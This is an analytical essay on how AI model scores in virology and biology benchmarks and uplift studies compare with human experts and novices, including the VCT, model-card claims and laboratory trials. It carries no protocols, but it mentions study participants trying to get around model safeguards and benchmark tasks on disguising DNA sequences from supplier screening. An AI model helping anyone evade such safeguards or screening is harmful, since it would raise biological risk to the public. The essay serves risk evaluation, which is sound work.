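Luck also affects each person's score. If a virologist with a true success rate of 22% answers ten questions, the score has a standard error of 13 percentage points. On a short set of questions, luck could therefore place a few virologists above a model that is better than they are, or below one that is worse. Because o3 outscored most of the group, luck probably moved more virologists above it than below it, so the 94% may be too low, though the small sample could have pushed the figure in either direction.

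### Which expert?

The newsletter issue *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* describes the people who wrote the VCT questions as PhD-level virologists. SecureBio required at least one year of graduate research, and the average was just under six years. Some of these experts could therefore have been partway through a doctorate.

The experts were specialists answering questions in areas they had chosen, which makes o3's result more impressive. A biologist with a doctorate in plant genetics would count as an expert in many studies but would be easier to outscore on this test.

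The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used this broader kind of expert. On its set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% across models from 2021 to 2023. The institute then wrote a harder test and gave it to biology PhD students, who had an hour per question and could look up anything online. In 2024 the best models did about as well as the students. The institute later examined what models can produce. According to Hindustan Times, it reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding is about whether models can do a task, and it doesn't depend on how many biologists could do the same.

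A third kind of expert would be someone who had worked in a weapons programme, and we can learn very little from the VCT about how a model compares with her. The test covers standard methods that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, whereas a weapons scientist has rarer knowledge, such as how to produce an agent in quantity. Hindustan Times notes that no study has examined whether AI could help someone keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale.

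#### One person or several

Virologists rarely troubleshoot alone. In an account of the VCT, a SecureBio virologist recalls taking failed experiments during their PhD to several colleagues, each of whom had spent years on a particular technique. The experts who took the test could use the internet but couldn't consult colleagues, so the baseline is probably lower than what a working laboratory could achieve.

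Consulting a few colleagues could raise an expert's score a lot. The imaginary virologist judges 78% of the statements correctly. If three people like her voted on each statement and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right 88% of the time, and the group would get all six statements right on 45% of the questions. A group of five would get all six right on 63%. Real colleagues learned from the same textbooks and share some mistakes, so they would gain less from voting. Still, a score like o3's is roughly what we might expect from a small committee of average virologists.

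SecureBio explains the models' success in a similar way. The answer to each question is a consensus among experts, and the models learned from text by many experts, so SecureBio thinks the models reproduce the "wisdom of the crowd". Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists. The article doesn't give the size of the teams.

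It also matters whether the model has to beat the average expert or the best one. Two of the 36 virologists beat o3. A state could recruit people like them, so it would gain less from the model's answers than a group with only an average virologist, or none.

#### Breadth

A model and a specialist can get the same score and still be useful for different things. Suppose a test has 20 questions from each of five specialties. A specialist who answers 18 correctly in her own field and 3 in each of the other four scores 30, and so does a model that answers 6 correctly in every field.

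The specialist is a far better adviser for a project within her field, with a 90% chance of being right against the model's 30%. But suppose a project needs one correct answer from each of the five fields. The specialist's chance of getting all five is 0.9 × 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%, while the model's is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The model's chance is about five times higher, but anyone relying on either would almost certainly fail. If the model's success rate rose to 60% in every field, its chance of getting all five would be about 8%. A team of five specialists, each 90% reliable in a different field, would have a 59% chance.

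The VCT's human baseline doesn't capture a model's advantage in breadth, because each virologist answered questions only in her own specialty. A virologist who matches a model in her specialty would probably score lower than it across all of virology. A model can also advise far more people at once than a virologist can.

### The baselines that developers print

Scores on the VCT have kept rising. In 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54% without the additional software in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for Grok 4.5. But it gives no expert score and doesn't say whether xAI used all the questions or only the text-only ones, so we can't tell how these scores compare with SecureBio's.

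The year before, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that the version developers use scored 60% on the text-only questions and the version in xAI's own apps scored 71%. It compared both scores with the experts' 22.1% and called them "superhuman". The experts' score comes from the full test, in which two thirds of the questions include images. The two versions of Grok 4 differ by 11 points, which is half of the experts' score.

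Using the wrong baseline probably made little difference to the human score. In 2026 SecureBio released a revised test, VCT-V2, with 279 questions, of which 107 are text-only. The experts' 21.1% in the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes from the text-only questions. The choice of questions could matter more for models, since a model that is good with text may be poor at reading images. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, with ten runs on each, and found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the original text-only questions. The best score on these questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

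Several related tests have expert baselines. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses such as influenza and poxviruses, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge. World-Class Biology requires written answers to research problems. BioLP-bench, like ProtocolQA, covers errors in laboratory procedures. The table combines figures from SecureBio, xAI, AI Frontiers and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

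| Test | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, all 322 questions | 22.1%, average of virologists in their own specialties | o3: 43.8% |
| VCT, original text-only questions | 22.1%, taken from the full test | Grok 4: 60% and 71% |
| VCT-V2, 107 text-only questions | 21.1%, experts | GLM-5.2: 56.4%; Beam: 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31%, a score above the median of biologists in their own fields | Beam: 61% |
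| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33%, a score above the median of biologists in their own fields | Beam: 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 14%, a score above the mean of PhD-level biologists | Beam: 37.9% |
| BioLP-bench | 38.4%, experts | Grok 4: 47% and 44% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79%, average of experts | o3: 78% |

Some of the human scores are averages, and others are round figures just above a median or a mean. Neither xAI nor the Beam report gives the number of people behind a baseline, so a reader can't work out the uncertainty.

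Human and model scores on the same test may come from different formats. The experts' 79% on ProtocolQA comes from multiple-choice questions, while xAI gave Grok 4.6 an open-ended version, which requires finding the most important mistake without a list of options. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, almost the same as the experts, but on a harder task. Grok 4.5 had scored 87.0% on the open-ended version, so the newer model did worse on ProtocolQA, although it did slightly better on the VCT.

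Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in the pathogen and molecular biology tests, but did very well on those they answered. Evaluators often count refusals as errors, which can make a knowledgeable model look worse than the experts. The low score then reflects the model's safeguards, which an attacker might get around.

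### From better than experts to dangerous

The case for alarm starts from the scarcity of virologists. AI Frontiers argues that the risk of a biological attack depends on how many people have the skills, how many of them want to use them, and how much harm they could do. It estimates that only a few hundred virologists have come from the top programmes, and that none has wanted to start a pandemic. If a chatbot gives hundreds of millions of people the same skills, the probability of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude. The newsletter *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* concludes that publicly available systems should not have virology capabilities that could easily be used for a weapon. SecureBio similarly wants public models to withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep their access.

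This argument can hold even if very few amateurs gain real skill from the model's advice. If there were 300 virologists and 300 million users, and one user in 10,000 gained that skill, that would add 30,000 people, a hundred times the original number. If the fraction were one in ten million, it would add only 30 people and the risk would hardly change. The argument therefore depends on a fraction that the VCT doesn't measure. It also depends on the starting number. Far more than a few hundred people have done advanced work in biology, and counting them would make the proportional increase smaller.

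The main objection, which McCaslin and colleagues and Ho and Berg raise about such tests in general, is that a high score is ambiguous, though a low one is reassuring. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus.

A model's failure to outscore experts can be stronger evidence about its abilities than success would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Suppose also that 95% of models with this ability would outscore experts on a written test, and that 60% of models without it would too. The evaluator's estimate should rise to 28% if the model outscores the experts and fall to 3% if it doesn't.

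Outscoring experts becomes even less informative as more models do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares thirteen models with public weights on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. All of them beat the expert reference, with scores between 48.3% and 61%, so it no longer separates them from each other. Beam scored highest, at about twice the expert reference, yet its developer, Reflection, rated its biological risk as "Limited". That rating means Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models, so outscoring the experts had little bearing on it.

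A low score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is less reassuring than it looks. SecureBio removed the questions that a non-expert could answer with a web search, but an amateur would meet plenty of easy problems before reaching the hard ones. A model that failed the VCT might still save her weeks on the easy problems. The virologists who averaged 22% can evidently do virology, and in their work they repeat experiments and ask colleagues, which the test doesn't allow.

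This becomes a practical problem when developers set their thresholds. In April 2025 AI Frontiers complained that companies were starting to set them so high that real virologists, who have the skills to cause great harm, would count as "not concerning enough". In August 2026 xAI placed Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and took this as a sign that the model offers limited practical help to people who already have training. One of the tests xAI uses for this is the VCT, on which Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, three times the experts' average. If that score is below the threshold for concern, so are the scores of nearly all the virologists who took the test.

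#### Is practical knowledge on the test?

Defenders of the VCT reply that it was designed to answer the objection about laboratory skill. Earlier tests covered textbook facts, but the VCT's questions come from experiments that went wrong. SecureBio describes them as the problems that virologists think a person is most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. A model that solves them has some of the knowledge that people used to learn only from colleagues.

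This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the VCT as a quiz. But a written question doesn't test manual skill, and the expert who wrote it has already decided which details of the failed experiment to mention. Cai also points out that the VCT measures a single exchange, while someone at the bench would come back with new results and confusions.

Evidence from longer tasks is mixed. Cai says that SecureBio has confirmed some model-written protocols in a laboratory. But Hindustan Times reports a study in which Anthropic gave PhD-level experts its Mythos and Opus models. Those experts worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet, yet every protocol contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail.

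Beam's results also suggest caution about using a model's answers to judge how well it would perform practical tasks. It came first on the pathogen questions but eleventh of thirteen on two tasks that required it to work with DNA sequences on a computer: designing fragments that a laboratory could join together, and disguising sequences from the screening that DNA suppliers use. The rankings are rough, because each task had only ten sequences and the top five models on the pathogen test were within a point of each other.

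Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. SecureBio accepts that even asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where she gets stuck and a model's expert advice becomes useful. That is plausible, but the VCT can't show how many beginners would get that far. The only non-experts involved in creating it tried to answer its questions with a search engine, so that SecureBio could discard any questions they got right.

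## What happens when students and untrained people are given a model?

Researchers run uplift studies to measure how much a model helps beginners. They recruit people who resemble the assumed user, such as science students or people who have never worked in a laboratory, and randomly divide them into two groups. The treatment group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare their results. Ideally, the graders don't know who had the model.

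Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from people who don't. If all the keenest students chose the model, their group would do better even if the model were useless. Random assignment tends to spread keenness, talent and prior knowledge evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. In small groups, though, chance can easily put most of the talented people in one group.

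A benchmark with a human baseline compares a model's score with the scores of people who don't use the model, so it doesn't measure how much the model would help them. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test and students score 10% on their own. If the students reached only 12% with the model's help, it would have raised their score by 2 points despite outscoring them by 50. A weaker model could help more. If it also scored 10%, but by correctly answering questions the students couldn't, they might reach 20% by relying on it for those questions.

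### Two studies from early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study of GPT-4 with 100 participants. Fifty had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and GPT-4.

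Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks that followed the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Specialists scored participants' written answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. "Accuracy" measured whether an answer included the key steps, and "completeness" whether it included the details needed to carry them out. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the PhDs and 0.25 points higher for the students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for the PhDs and 0.41 points higher for the students. Neither group worked faster with the model.

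None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. Testing more differences makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, and correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off to 0.1%. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else, but doesn't specify whether this applies to the PhDs or the students.

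Such corrections protect against false alarms. OpenAI pointed out that with dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. It also counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that threshold with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

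The study can't show whether experts gain more from a model than students do, because the PhDs had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the PhDs', and students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

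*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study at the research organisation RAND. Teams made up mainly of experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). Some teams had the internet, and others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

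In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) notes that RAND recruited 15 groups of three people, and warns against treating the findings as conclusive. With so few teams, one unusually good team could hide a modest effect or create the appearance of one. A model that doesn't help experts plan an attack might still help an amateur, who has more to learn from it. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample, different marking scheme and non-refusing model might explain why it saw a slight gain and RAND saw none.

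### Untrained people at a screen

Models had improved a great deal by 2025. That year, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities ran the study reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). Participants in the treatment group could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study.

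Ten of the participants came mostly from outside science and technology. They had studied subjects such as English, film and sociology, although one was taking a degree in computer science. Over two months they answered questions from six tests, including the VCT, and switched between working with and without the models from task to task, so each person served partly as their own control. The other 47 had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without the models on two longer sets of tasks, one of which allowed up to 13 hours.

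Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with the models, while expert virologists had scored 22.2% without models. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

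The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. This number is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so at 5% accuracy they are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%.

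The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of correct answers grows when people score higher without a model. If the novices had answered half the questions correctly without one, the same odds ratio would have raised their score to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so a novice who scores 5% without a model would score between 12% and 27% with one. Even with the best models of mid-2025, the novices got more than four out of five answers wrong.

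#### How secure is the lead over the experts?

The researchers gave each of 60 VCT questions to two participants, which makes about 120 answers. If half came from people with models, 27.7% is about 17 correct answers and 5.1% is about three. A score of 27.7% on 60 answers has a standard error of about 6 points, so the novices' 5.5-point lead over the experts could easily be luck, but their gain of more than 22 points from the models almost certainly isn't. This calculation slightly understates the uncertainty, because the answers came from only ten people and aren't fully independent.

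The novices also had up to an hour and a half for each VCT question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. With another hour, some of the experts might have found their mistakes. Still, the comparison shows that an untrained person with a model and plenty of time can answer such questions about as well as a virologist with 30 minutes or less, which would have been remarkable a few years earlier.

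#### When the novices got in the way

On most tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices who had access to it. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the novices' 25.3%. Novices who copied its answers would have done much better, but they couldn't have known in advance which model was best. On the pathogen test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost exactly the same as the novices. The novices beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

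The size of the gain also depended on what the control group already had. In the 13-hour virology task, the researchers gave all participants the paper describing the laboratory method they needed. People with models then scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suspect that the models stopped helping because participants no longer had to find the right paper. They also accidentally left part of the instructions out of one question, which makes the result somewhat less reliable.

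On a programming task about breaking up gene sequences, by contrast, participants with models averaged 77.8% and those without averaged 16.7%. Everyone in both groups scored zero on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. An average over eight sets of tasks therefore combines results ranging from no improvement to the more than fivefold improvement on the VCT, but an attacker would care about the particular tasks her project required.

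### Beginners in a real laboratory

All of these participants worked at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first received four hours of training in using language models.

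The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

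The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table also gives the success rate for each task. All rates except those for cell culture and the core tasks combined were calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

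| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. Cell culture came closest (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture results were 80% with models and 63% without, a statistically significant difference.

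So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered beforehand.

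The models helped more clearly with partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. An attacker with no deadline might turn an early lead into success, but the hard steps at the end might also stop her however quickly she reached them.

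The trial also provides little evidence about how many people in a large population could become dangerous. AI Frontiers' argument about chatbots and pandemics can hold even if only one user in 10,000 gains a virologist's skill. With 77 people in each group, the trial couldn't reliably detect even one extra success per hundred participants, which is a hundred times that rate. On the other hand, completing the core tasks falls far short of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask participants to combine the steps into one continuous procedure.

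#### A pilot with ten people

A smaller, three-day experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results slightly more favourable to the model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the protein the body turns into insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

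On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Even if o1 had made no difference, at least three of the four people who succeeded would have been in the o1 group by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had succeeded. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without, a difference of one person. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

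Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect. They argue that laboratory uplift studies will usually be too small for formal significance tests, and that researchers should instead record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. This is useful for understanding why a model helps. But a company deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also needs to know how large the effect is, and measuring that requires more participants.

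### Who counts as a novice?

The studies describe their participants in quite different ways, and only some of them resemble the people described in companies' thresholds.

| Study | People tested | Training in biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students, alongside 50 PhDs | At least one university course |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Mainly experts |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 10 people mostly from outside science, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program | "Little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments", by their own account |
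| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees of a national laboratory | No previous laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates | At most two weeks of hands-on work in cell culture, DNA assembly or a common method of measuring DNA and RNA |

Hong and colleagues came closest to testing the people with basic technical backgrounds whom OpenAI and Anthropic have in mind. About half of their participants studied biological sciences, and another third studied other sciences, engineering or mathematics. But most hadn't finished a degree, and the two-week limit on laboratory experience excluded biology graduates who had spent a summer in a laboratory. Those graduates would count as novices under OpenAI's definition, and they might have completed more of the tasks. The trial may therefore understate what OpenAI's novice could do, with or without a model.

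The ten people who took the VCT had less relevant training than either company's definition of a novice requires. Their results suggest that people who meet those definitions would do at least as well on the same questions, since a science graduate can presumably use a model at least as well as a film graduate. A Los Alamos employee with no laboratory experience is harder to compare with these groups, because that description could fit a physicist or an accountant.

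Among novices, reasoning ability may matter more than training. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with more prior experience in biology were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of success. A threshold defined by education doesn't capture reasoning ability, and a bright amateur may be more dangerous than a mediocre graduate.

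### Why did the models help at a screen but not at the bench?

On tasks done at a computer, the models made novices about three and a half times as accurate. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues' best estimate of the improvement was 1.4 times, and they couldn't rule out that the models made no difference. Both groups of researchers used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory participants later got GPT-5 as well, so the age of the models can't explain the gap. Refusals can't explain it either, because the laboratory versions had no safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Better models may explain why novices gained so much more in 2025 than the students in OpenAI's study had gained from GPT-4, although the tasks were also different.

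The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video shows what sterile technique looks like. The 13-hour virology task also supports this explanation. Once everyone had the right paper, the models gave no clear advantage, so much of their value in computer-based tasks may lie in finding information, which isn't enough to keep cells alive in a laboratory.

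The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well, however. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling, and not at all with DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents before starting any lab work. In the chat logs, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for DNA assembly, which may explain the difference. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to have asked for the right ones. The models' errors contributed to the failures in this task, as did the participants' lack of practical skill.

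An expert might have caught those mistakes, but novices often can't, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the screen study, when participants who had models reported 100% confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. In an early version of the Los Alamos experiment, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A volunteer would notice that error at once, but might not notice a plausible instruction to use the wrong reagent until the experiment failed days later.

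Mistakes also accumulate in a long procedure. Suppose a protocol has ten steps and a model has a 90% chance of giving correct advice on each. A novice who follows all the advice has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finishing without a mistake. An expert who catches half of the model's errors has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). On a multiple-choice test, a wrong answer loses the points for one question and doesn't affect the next.

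The novices may also have failed to get the best advice the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a struggling cell culture might have got them better advice. But people who used the models more heavily, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much. The evidence for this explanation is stronger in tasks done on a computer, where the models often did better alone and novices who deferred to them more tended to score higher. Deferring to the models would have been a mistake in DNA assembly, though, and a novice has little way of telling when to do it.

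These explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. If the main obstacle is manual skill, a better chatbot will help only a little, at least until it can watch someone work and correct her. But a more accurate model could help a great deal if wrong advice is the main obstacle, particularly with DNA assembly, one of the tasks that kept most people from finishing. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The experts who used Anthropic's newer Mythos and Opus models still had a fatal error in every protocol. But they only wrote protocols, and someone working at the bench could have discovered an error, gone back to the model and tried again.

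## Can the general public serve as the yardstick?

Every comparison group so far depends on who agreed to take part. A different set of virologists, for example, might have scored higher or lower on the VCT. In principle, a standard based on everyone in the world avoids this problem because nobody chooses who belongs to it.

It would also put different tests on one scale. Experts averaged 22% on the VCT and 79% on ProtocolQA, but the experts and the marking rules differed, so these numbers don't show which test requires rarer knowledge. If we knew that one person in 50,000 could answer a typical question on one test and one in 2,000 on the other, we could compare the tests directly.

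Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose a scale of this kind in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They object that AI researchers usually compare models with people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or workers on crowdsourcing sites. Psychologists call many such samples WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. A model that reaches "human level" on such a baseline has matched a narrow and unusual group of people.

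Recruitment can matter even for an everyday skill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native English speakers recruited online scored 69.0%, and those who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%. Local students with training in English, who weren't native speakers, scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would be above the online groups but below the students.

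### The ADeLe scales

The proposal builds on ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method for rating what a question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Its 18 scales each run from 0 to 5+ and include logical reasoning, attention and five kinds of knowledge. The knowledge levels follow schooling, from elementary school at level 1 through high school at level 3 to graduate education or beyond at 5+. In the natural sciences, the parts of a plant are at level 1 and Mendel's laws of inheritance are at level 3.

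GPT-4o used written descriptions and examples of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample by hand. On natural science questions, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.94 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as long as the question doesn't demand more of anything else. Unlike the percentage of questions answered correctly, this measure depends little on the mix of questions in a benchmark. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its percentage to below 40% without changing its ability.

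Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on new tasks. Predictions were less reliable for whole benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen, as would be the case with a new virology test. The average score for separating successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

ADeLe levels are criterion-referenced, since they come from descriptions of what a task requires. But Zhou and colleagues also wanted a level 4 in knowledge to be comparable with a level 4 in reasoning, so they added a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, or one in 1,000 at level 4. They took this rule from statistics on how many people reach each stage of education, and extended it to the other scales without checking it against test scores.

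### From test scores to the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to supply that check. They collected questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is public:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 9 and 13
- ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles whose original sample was about 97,000 people, mostly students and about three-quarters of them in the United States
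- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older British adults
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 residents of the United States and Britain answered

A language model uses the ADeLe descriptions to rate what each question demands. A model then estimates how many people worldwide could answer it. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to work out how fast a man walks from a formula that connects his steps per minute with the length of his pace. Only 19% got it right. The model receives the question, the 19% figure and a description of the pupils, then estimates how likely a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would be to succeed. The prompt lists factors to consider, including access to education, forgetting after school, health and cognitive decline.

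The difficulty of the question is then

L = −log_B(p)

where *p* is the share of the world's population who would succeed. The base, *B*, is the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. With B = 10 and a world population of 8 billion, the levels work out as follows.

| Share who would succeed | Level | People worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 800 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 8 million |
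| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 8 million | 6.9 | 1,000 |

A skill that only 1,000 people have is near level 6.9, well beyond the calibrated range, which ends at 5. AI Frontiers' argument refers to a few hundred virologists from top programmes. If there are 300 of them, a skill that only they have is at level 7.4.

A question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3 by this formula but at level 4 by Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb. Their more formal definition uses the number of people you would have to test to be 95% sure of finding one who succeeds. For this question, that is about 3,000 people, or level 3.5. The number of people described by a safety threshold written only as "level 5" could therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending on the rule used.

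#### The base for knowledge

Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for each ability. For knowledge, they took the questions that required at least as much knowledge as any other ability, averaged the estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level and fitted a straight line through the averages. The line rises by 0.71 per level, so the base is 10^0.71, or about 5.1. The bases for other abilities range from 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. Romero and colleagues conclude that, once the scales are comparable, current models compare more favorably with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

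They consider the knowledge scale well calibrated and see no need to change it. But the difference between a base of 5.1 and a base of 10 grows with each level. With a base of 5.1, level 5 means about one person in 3,400, or 2.4 million people worldwide, about thirty times as many as with a base of 10. A skill that 1,000 people have is at level 6.9 with a base of 10 and level 9.8 with a base of 5.1. The fitted line doesn't start at zero, and allowing for that would make level 5 rarer than one in 3,400, though still more common than one in 100,000. The line is also fitted to at most five averages, each calculated from a language model's estimates.

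### How good are the estimates?

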